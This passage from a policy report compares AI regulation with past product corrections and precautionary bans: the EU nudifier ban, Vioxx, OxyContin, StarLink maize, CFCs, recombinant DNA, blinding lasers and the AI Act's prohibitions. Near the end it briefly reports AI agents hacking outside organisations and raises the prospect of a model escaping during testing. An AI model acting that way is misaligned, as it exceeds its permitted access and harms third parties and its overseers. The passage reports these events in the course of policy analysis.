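These images are also easier to regulate because the victims are identifiable. An authority can ask whether a particular woman agreed to a particular image, whereas for many AI risks it has to estimate how much a system raises the chance of harm to people nobody can name. The woman's consent separates acceptable from unacceptable uses far more precisely than any general judgement about nudity could.

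The case for banning a general image editor is much weaker, because people use it for many harmless purposes. The recitals explicitly leave providers free to develop the technical capability. Requiring effective safeguards before such a product is released gives most of the protection of a ban and keeps most of the product's benefits. The timing matters because xAI added safeguards only after release, and they did nothing for people whose images were already circulating.

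### Where to draw the definition

A broad ban could cover art, medical simulations and fashion apps that show clothes on a customer's photograph, so EU lawmakers limited the rule to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. They also excluded partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts.

The ban's narrow scope makes it less likely to prohibit innocent products, but it also leaves out much of what happened on X, because it generally doesn't cover a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 60% of the confirmed cases involved more revealing clothing and 42% involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body. The second group included requests as limited as unbuttoning a shirt. Many of these images humiliated the people in them but would probably still be lawful under the ban. Extending the ban to cover them would be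 difficult because the same edit can be abuse or a shop's fitting-room feature, depending on who asked for it and why.

Companies also have to guess what counts as "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Commission announced draft guidelines in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* on the day the ban began, with comments open until 8 January 2027. A cautious provider may block many lawful edits in the meantime. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. The haste probably added to companies' uncertainty, but a slower review would have left the nudifier sites legal for longer.

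### Tools that are already available

The ban forces sites that were already operating to withdraw, and it has started badly. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning it took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture instead of a real person's photograph. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

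One site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, said that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras". The first day is too early to judge enforcement, but fines may not deter many of these sites because they are small and outside the EU.

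Regulators may have more success with the companies the sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream firms such as Google and the internet infrastructure provider Cloudflare, and that Meta was carrying advertisements for the platform behind one site. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues would go further and legally require payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

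None of these measures affects a model running on someone's own computer. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which is open-weight and so cannot be recalled. The EU rule takes account of open-source release in determining what corrections a provider can reasonably make, which is realistic but means that less correction is possible. The AI Act also generally exempts purely personal use, so whether a man can legally make such images at home for himself depends on national criminal law.

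This objection is weaker here than it is for biological weapons, because the harm from nudifiers comes from many separate acts, and a ban that stops only some of them still spares some victims. The 1,526 confirmed cases on X came from 839 users. Of those, 669 appeared only once, accounting for about 44% of the cases. Many of these one-time users would probably not install a model at home to get the same picture. The nine most active users account for another 20% and are the most likely to look for another tool.

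## Four products changed or withdrawn after sale

Companies have sold AI models to the public for only a few years, so the long-term results of correcting one are not yet known. Regulators have far more experience with medicines, crops and industrial chemicals. The painkillers Vioxx and OxyContin, StarLink maize and the gases called CFCs were all changed or withdrawn after they went on sale, and researchers have had many years to study what followed.

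### Vioxx: the injuries remained after sales stopped

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. Older drugs such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx was designed to block only COX-2. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004.

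The trial that led to the withdrawal, called APPROVe, tested whether the painkiller Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps, which sometimes turn into cancer. Researchers randomly assigned 2,587 people who had previously had polyps to take either 25 mg of Vioxx or a placebo every day. The drug reduced the risk of new polyps by about a quarter, according to *Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention*, but it also nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events (relative risk 1.92, 95% interval 1.19 to 3.11).

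That result is based on 46 people in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group who had such events, according to *Protective Effects of Long-Term Usage of Cyclo-Oxygenase-2 Inhibitors on Colorectal Cancer*. Death rates were similar in the two groups. Robert Bresalier and colleagues' 2005 paper on the trial gives rates of 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a difference of about one extra event for every 140 patient-years of use. Many patients with bad arthritis might accept that risk for themselves, but across millions of users it adds up to a large number of heart attacks.

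Drawing on the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in a 2005 study that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States while it was on sale. The estimate extrapolates from particular groups of patients to the whole country, so it is much less certain than the trial result.

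The first strong warning came in November 2000, almost four years before the withdrawal, when researchers published VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. People taking Vioxx had half the rate of serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those taking naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean either that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA added the findings to the drug's label in April 2002 but let sales continue.

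Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the trials in the order they finished, to see when the danger should have become clear. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), they found that the trials available by the end of 2000 already showed 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack. They saw little sign that naproxen's protective effect could explain this. If the extra heart disease that Graham estimated was spread evenly over the 64 months of sales, about 70% of it, or 62,000 to 98,000 cases, came after the end of 2000.

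The evidence was less clear in 2000 than it looks in hindsight, and pooling trials of different doses and patients requires some judgement. Still, the case is a reason not to rely on use to reveal harm. Millions of people took Vioxx without its danger becoming obvious, because heart attacks are common among older people and no doctor could tell which ones the drug had caused. A placebo-controlled trial revealed the danger with 72 events. Gans's models of learning by doing assume that wider use makes a harm easier to discover, which may not be true when the harm is hard to distinguish from events that happen anyway.

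In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, which compensated patients but did not restore their health.

Much like Merck, the provider of a hosted AI model can stop further use at once but cannot undo an injury. Harms such as gradually increasing loneliness could also go unnoticed among millions of users until somebody runs a proper comparison. But AI companies can run one much faster than drug companies can, by randomly giving users different versions of a model, unless the harm takes years to develop.

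### OxyContin: a safer pill and a more dangerous substitute

OxyContin is a pill that slowly releases oxycodone, an opioid. People could get the whole dose at once by crushing the original pill and snorting or injecting it. The FDA approved a new version in April 2010, and the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, began selling it that August, according to *Protocol*, the plan for a study of overdoses after the change. The new pill was hard to break, crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed it whole still got the same drug.

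In principle this was an ideal correction, because it targeted misuse and left the medical benefit alone, but it did nothing to treat addiction. Many of the people misusing OxyContin were already dependent on opioids, and heroin was a cheap alternative. Most of them were not getting OxyContin from a doctor for pain. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* cites a 2007 study of 27,816 people entering addiction treatment, in which 78% of those who had used OxyContin said that nobody had prescribed it to them for a medical reason.

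The change worked if judged only by the misuse of OxyContin. *Protocol* reports that abuse of the drug fell and then levelled off, and that overdoses attributed to prescription opioids also fell. Over the same period, annual heroin deaths in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 13,000 in 2015.

Two groups of economists tested whether the new pill had caused part of that rise. They could not compare places with and without it, because Purdue changed the pill everywhere at the same time. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula instead used a national survey of drug use to compare states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. If the new pill led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been most common.

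In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert and her co-authors show that after OxyContin was reformulated, its misuse fell most in the states where it had been highest, and heroin deaths rose fastest in the same states. They estimate that the reformulated pill could explain up to 80% of the threefold increase in heroin deaths after 2010. They find much less evidence that it reduced overdose deaths overall.

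In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power used statistical tests to find the month in which trends in opioid consumption and heroin deaths changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, when the new pill arrived, and heroin deaths began to climb a month later. Heroin deaths rose more in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. Evans, Lieber and Power conclude that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

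Neither study is an experiment, and American drug policy was changing in other ways. States were closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioid prescriptions with little medical supervision. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* treats those closures as an important reason people lost their supply and the new OxyContin as only a possible contributor. The closures took years, so they don't explain well a sudden turn within a month of Purdue's change. But they probably contributed to the later growth in heroin deaths, so the 80% figure is best read as an upper limit.

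The one-for-one replacement could have happened even if only some users switched to heroin. Suppose 100 people misuse a pill, each with a 1% annual risk of dying from it, and a new version eliminates that risk for anyone who stays with the pill or quits. If 25 of them move to a substitute with a 4% annual risk, the expected number of deaths is still one a year, even though the other 75 are safer.

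Changing the pill might still have been worthwhile if it had stopped enough people from ever starting. Studies of the first few years would largely miss that benefit. But in a 2021 follow-up, Powell and Pacula found that the states most exposed to the change later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and other illegal drugs, and that total overdose deaths rose. They suggest that the new customers helped the illegal market grow. This makes it harder to defend the change as a short-term loss for a long-term gain, although the pill's effects are also harder to separate from other causes over a longer period.

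Canada later debated whether to require abuse-deterrent pills by law. Many opponents doubted that the rule would help enough people. Most Canadian opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting pills, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, so even pills that could not be crushed would not have prevented them.

An AI company that tightens its filters could make the same mistake if it counts only conversations on its own service, where harmful ones may fall because the heaviest users have moved to an unfiltered open-weight model. The opioid comparison exaggerates the likely harm, however. Opioid withdrawal makes people physically ill, and a single dose of heroin can kill. Nobody has shown that the chatbots people turn to after losing a favourite are worse than the original to anything close to the same degree.

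### StarLink maize: a limit on use that nobody could enforce

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) licensed StarLink, a maize variety that Aventis CropScience had genetically engineered to make an insecticidal protein called Cry9C. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* explains that the protein withstood heat and broke down slowly in the human gut, so it might cause allergies. Studies had not settled the question, so the EPA allowed farmers to grow StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food.

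This mitigation seemed reasonable, since livestock farmers could use the crop while Aventis gathered more evidence on allergies. But it would work only if everyone who grew, carried, stored or milled the maize kept it apart from other maize that looked the same.

In September 2000 a coalition of consumer and environmental groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Neither Aventis nor the EPA had noticed. Companies recalled around 300 food products, and Aventis gave up its licence.

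StarLink could get into food at several points. Its pollen could blow onto neighbouring farms and fertilise other maize there. Aventis was supposed to make growers leave a buffer strip around their fields and sell the harvest only for approved uses, but many farmers said they had never heard of these conditions. After the harvest, grain elevators pooled maize from many farms, so one truckload could leave traces in a whole bin. Farmers planted StarLink on about 600,000 acres over three years, less than half a percent of the country's maize, according to *Molecular farming navigates a complex regulatory landscape*. It still contaminated millions of tons of other maize, as *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* reports.

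The protein also turned up in seed that companies were selling as other varieties, so farmers could have planted it in 2001 without knowing. The US government bought back hundreds of thousands of bags of that seed. Seeds left in the ground cause a similar problem. In 2002 the company ProdiGene failed to clear away plants that had sprouted from the previous year's maize, which it had engineered to produce a pig vaccine. The plants contaminated a soybean crop. *Crop Biotechnology and Product Stewardship* describes an engineered wheat that its developer had tested but never sold. In 2013 the wheat was found growing on a farm in Oregon.

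Removing StarLink cost Aventis an estimated $500 million. Companies and officials carried out about 4 million tests on 4 billion bushels of maize, or one test for every 25 tonnes. Japan was still finding StarLink in American shipments at the end of 2002. The FDA withdrew its advice to test maize for the Cry9C protein in April 2008, more than seven years after StarLink was found in taco shells. By then, the EPA had concluded that the protein was almost entirely gone from the food supply.

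Nobody established that StarLink harmed anyone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from 17 people who thought they had reacted to it and found no sign of an allergy to Cry9C. Most of the damage therefore came from the failed restriction and the clean-up. The restriction may have guarded against a danger that did not exist, but that does not make it a mistake, because nobody knew in 1998 whether Cry9C caused allergies. If the EPA had refused to license StarLink until the allergy question was settled, Aventis would have lost some sales and avoided the recall.

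The EPA drew a similar conclusion and announced in 2001 that it would no longer license engineered crops for animal feed alone. A developer would have to show that a crop was safe as food before selling it at all. In effect, the agency replaced a form of mitigation with a narrow ban because it had learned that the mitigation did not work.

A licence that forbids certain uses of open weights has the same weakness as the restriction on StarLink maize, because it relies on the cooperation of every later holder, including people who never agreed to it. StarLink was easier to remove than open weights would be, because inspectors had a cheap test for its protein and most farmers buy new maize seed each year, so the variety largely died out once sales stopped. A copied model keeps working without being renewed, and fine-tuning can make it hard to recognise.

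### CFCs: a ban that worked slowly

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and as solvents. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which began to phase the gases out. In the terms used for AI, this was a forced withdrawal of products that had been on sale for half a century, though people often call it a ban.

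The Montreal Protocol is by most measures the most successful environmental treaty. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty. The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell, quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), thinks that if emissions had continued at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s, they would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century.

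The ban could not remove gas that was already in the air. A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time it takes for about 63% of a release to disappear. The lifetimes in the table come from the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) 2022 ozone assessment, and the other columns are derived from them.

| Gas | Atmospheric lifetime | Share of a 1987 release left in 2026 | Share left in 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
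| CFC-11 | 52 years | 47% | 22% |
| CFC-113 | 93 years | 66% | 43% |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 68% | 46% |

Old refrigerators and insulation also leak CFCs made before the ban. The amount of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

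The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. *NASA Confirms* (Cassella, 2026) gives the 2070s as the likely date for the Antarctic if countries continue to enforce the treaty. Another full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). On either Antarctic date, recovery will come around eighty years or more after the agreement to withdraw the gases.

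Progress is also hard to see from one year to the next, and a government that judged the treaty by the 2026 ozone hole alone might think it had failed. That hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, although the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped the cold air in which ozone breaks down. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

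Violations and exemptions have slowed the ozone layer's recovery a little. Countries agreed to end all production of CFC-11 by 2010, but monitoring stations later detected more of it in the air than legal sources could explain. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* finds that these emissions had so far done little damage, but that recovery could take about two years longer if the secretly produced CFC-11 had gone into foam, which releases it slowly.

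The exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, may be more serious. Governments exempted them because they expected only 0.5% to escape and production to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical leak rate at 3.6% and found that production had grown. Without new measures, they expect these emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years (range six to 11).

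Replacements made the withdrawal much easier to accept. Spray cans could use other propellants, and the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. In 1987 companies did not yet sell a full set of replacements, and the original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990 and then brought the date forward, as companies found they could make and sell alternatives. The treaty probably sped this up, since a guaranteed end to CFCs gave chemical companies a reason to invest in replacements. A regulator who waits for a perfect substitute before acting may therefore wait longer than necessary.

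A fund that richer countries pay into has also helped developing countries switch. In November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier funding.

The replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, as Wang (2026) notes in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to reduce HFCs. The outcome was still better than with OxyContin, because households that gave up a CFC refrigerator got one that worked just as well, while many people who gave up OxyContin found no substitute except heroin.

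A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would, like the CFC ban, prevent new releases but leave the old ones in circulation. The problem is worse with weights, because CFCs slowly break down and cannot multiply, while one saved file can be copied thousands of times. Scientists can also detect secret CFC production by sampling the air, but nobody has a comparable way to detect a model running on a private computer.

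### How often correction works

People still discuss Vioxx, OxyContin and StarLink because something went badly wrong, and CFCs because the damage was global. Researchers rarely study a company that finds a fault early and quietly fixes it. These cases can therefore show how correction fails, but not how often. Hansen and Tickner's review of false alarms had the same limitation, since it began with complaints.

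Medicines are one of the few areas where researchers have started from a complete list of products. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved in that decade. The agency or the manufacturer later took significant safety action on 71 of them (32%), but withdrew only three for safety reasons. Nearly all the other actions were new warnings to doctors and patients.

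Those figures suggest that regulators often need to correct a product after approval but seldom need to remove it, at least when they require large trials first. They do not measure how well the warnings worked or how many patients were harmed before the warnings were issued, and they omit harms that nobody detected. The rate could be quite different for AI models, which in most countries can go on sale without any trial comparable to a drug's.

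How long the problems took to emerge may be more relevant to AI. Among the drugs that needed action, the first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after 21 months. If a model's harm took as long to recognise as a typical drug's, the provider would probably have replaced the model before anyone knew, and researchers would have to work out whether its successors caused the same harm.

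## Bans adopted before the harm

Regulators who wait for proof of harm may get it only after millions of people have used a product, as happened with Vioxx. The alternative is to ban something before anyone has shown that it does harm. Scientists did this with some genetic experiments in 1974, governments did it with blinding lasers in 1995, and the European Union has done it with several uses of AI since 2025. The three cases differ in who decided, what evidence they had, what exactly they banned and how easily the ban can be changed.

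### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists imposed on themselves

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine genes from bacteria with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to warn him that the combined DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed the next stage because he could not be certain that it was safe for his staff.

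Two years later, other researchers put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it as they multiplied. Worried scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

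Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. The harm they feared would have been irreversible, because nobody could have recalled bacteria that had begun to spread among people and animals.

Every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause probably held partly because the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the first experiments with the technique, and because no company yet had a product to sell. In the worked example's terms, the probability *s* that a rival would step in was low.

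In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a rule against eating, while the highest required airlocks and showers. The participants kept a narrower ban, deferring the experiments they considered most dangerous, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, and the growth of more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

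The participants' best idea was to use bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, so that an escape would partly correct itself as the bacteria died out. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted this approach in its 1976 guidelines, which combined physical barriers with three grades of biological containment. At the middle grade, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside. That is a strong barrier against small escapes. But a dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a spill of ten litres would release about 10 trillion, of which 100,000 might survive.

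### How the guidelines were loosened

The NIH soon began to relax the rules, as Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress. By 1978 officials considered the original version unnecessarily strict. The revised version of that December required the NIH to publish each proposed change to the guidelines at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public. In 1980 the agency allowed weaker physical barriers for some experiments with K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. In 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.

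That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another scientist proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments.

This is good evidence that people can lift a precautionary ban when the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. But the pause did not itself show that the danger was smaller. The Asilomar statement says that evaluating the hazards had been "extremely difficult", and it calls for new research into whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside. Scientists gained most of their confidence later, by doing experiments under containment. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whom Fredrickson quotes, wondered how anyone could find out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk". In Gans's terms,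 the scientists learned by doing, and the pause was valuable mainly because it gave them time to design a safer way to learn.

Commercial interest was also growing while the NIH relaxed the rules. In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. The prospect of profit, as well as the evidence, may therefore have added to the pressure for looser rules, but the committee refused to make the guidelines voluntary, which suggests that it did not simply give way.

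### Who was left out

Most of the people who decided on the pause and its end wanted to do the research themselves. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended the Asilomar conference, but the public had no vote there. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff also objected to the next stage, because the NIH would be regulating research it paid for.

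The scientists also lacked some of the expertise they needed. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling germs. The Asilomar statement acknowledges that they did not usually study how bacteria survive in the wild, and it requests help from people who did. The statement is almost entirely about safety and does not discuss whether anyone should alter human genes or use the technique to make weapons.

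After Asilomar, outsiders won a say in how the research was regulated. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel, which had no specialists in the field, recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Its conclusion was close to the scientists' own, so including outsiders at Asilomar might not have changed the safety rules much, though it might have made people trust them sooner. Fredrickson describes five years of hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Members of Congress proposed several bills, including one for a total moratorium, but none passed. In December 1978 the NIH added 14 people to its committee, six of whom were not biologists.

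The pause itself stopped some experiments for seven months, so even a small chance of preventing an epidemic would have justified it. The years of conflict make the full downside harder to judge. Berg later suggested that early caution contributed to the technology's success, while Fredrickson thinks scientists put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves.

### Blinding lasers: a narrow ban on an unpopular weapon

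The injury that blinding lasers cause was well understood, but it was uncertain what armies would do with them. Looking directly into even a low-power beam can destroy the part of the retina used to see fine detail, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By 1995 a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, but no army had used such weapons widely.

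Governments adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995 in Vienna, at a conference reviewing a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*). The United States had opposed a ban nine months earlier. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that a ban would make it harder to use lasers for legitimate purposes on the battlefield, and that this outweighed any humanitarian benefit (Laser Focus World, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*).

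The final wording largely met his objection. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight. Armies must also take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people with other lasers.

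The definition leaves a great deal legal:

- Armies may use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and disable the enemy's optical equipment, even if someone is accidentally blinded.
- They may use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.
- The main prohibition covers damage to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. It does not protect a soldier looking through binoculars, which concentrate the beam.
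- Countries may still develop and store the banned weapons, because the protocol covers only use and transfer.

A rule based on design also requires proof of what a weapon's makers intended. The British proposal to criminalise tools designed for making intimate images has the same weakness.

The protocol took effect in 1998, and blinding lasers have not become an ordinary weapon of war. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the ban, because armies have many other ways to stop enemy soldiers. Loosening the ban would require the member countries to agree, but any of them can leave with a year's notice.

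### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The AI Act's bans are less clearly ahead of the harm. Companies such as Clearview AI, for example, had already collected billions of photographs of faces before lawmakers prohibited the practice. The European Commission's original proposal in 2021 contained four bans, and negotiations with the Parliament and national governments doubled the number. Article 5 has prohibited these eight practices since 2 February 2025:

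| Prohibited practice | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | Applies only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate or belongs to an unrelated context |
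| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality |
| Collecting faces from the internet or security cameras for recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are legal |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully obtained data is legal |
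| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three kinds of police operation are exempt |

The ban on tools for making sexualised images joined the list in December 2026.

Police can use live biometric identification, such as face recognition on street cameras, to look for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They can also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country has to pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions, and a court or independent authority has to approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

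Deletion is a sensible remedy for the data, but it does not help anyone officers wrongly detained in the meantime. The ban also covers only live identification. Police can search recorded footage for a face under less strict conditions, even though the person may lose just as much privacy.

### Where the Act considers reversibility

The Act does mention whether a harm can be undone, but in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Companies can sell these systems if they meet requirements such as testing and human oversight. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already on it. Among other factors, the Commission must consider how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcome with the technical means available.

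The same clause adds that an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easy to reverse. This makes the test almost useless for distinguishing cases, because a use can only join the list if it threatens one of those three things. Nearly every serious candidate will therefore count as hard to reverse, whether the harm is a wrongly rejected job application or a fatal accident.

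The criterion seems to have had little influence so far. The European Commission's first review of both lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), names several of the Article 7 factors but not this one. It treats AI for independent learning as generally less risky than the uses already listed, citing limited evidence of harm and no recorded incidents. Acemoglu and Lensman, by contrast, chose secondary education as their example of a sector that could get stuck with AI. After a postponement described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the high-risk rules will not apply to most listed uses until 2 December 2027.

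The Commission uses a different test for bans, asking whether a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and whether other EU laws already deal with it. It can add or remove high-risk uses by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or national governments object, but only new legislation can change the bans. Correcting a mistaken ban would therefore require the full lawmaking process, whereas the NIH committee was able to relax its rules several times in four years.

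The Commission must review both lists every year, but its first review was poorly suited to catching irreversible harm early. Officials examined 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025 and set aside hypothetical ones. About 30% of the total seemed relevant to one of the lists. The main gap they found in the bans was sexualised images, which had already harmed many people. They also noted repeated concerns about AI companions, but chose to monitor them over the coming years as more users become attached to them.

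One country suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malicious software. The Commission thought existing law covered the danger well enough and promised to keep monitoring it.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it does not prohibit any general-purpose model for being too capable. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

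The code lists difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk "systemic", along with speed and the ability to spread from one system to another. It suggests staged access as a possible safeguard, such as not publishing the weights at first. This is close to the economic case for keeping options open. However, the code leaves each developer to define acceptable risk, and it sets no stricter limit for releases that nobody can withdraw.

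Under the code, a developer that finds a model's risk unacceptable should restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary. If the model's weights are open, a developer that followed the code mechanically could discover the problem too late to do so.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The eight bans applied for 18 months before authorities could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the EU's AI Office handles enforcement for systems from companies that also make the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, but in May some countries had still not designated theirs.

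The most prominent cases so far concern the rules for general-purpose models, not the bans. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A ban on selling or using a system may apply too late to prevent harm that starts in the laboratory.

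In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

### Whether irreversibility explains what was banned

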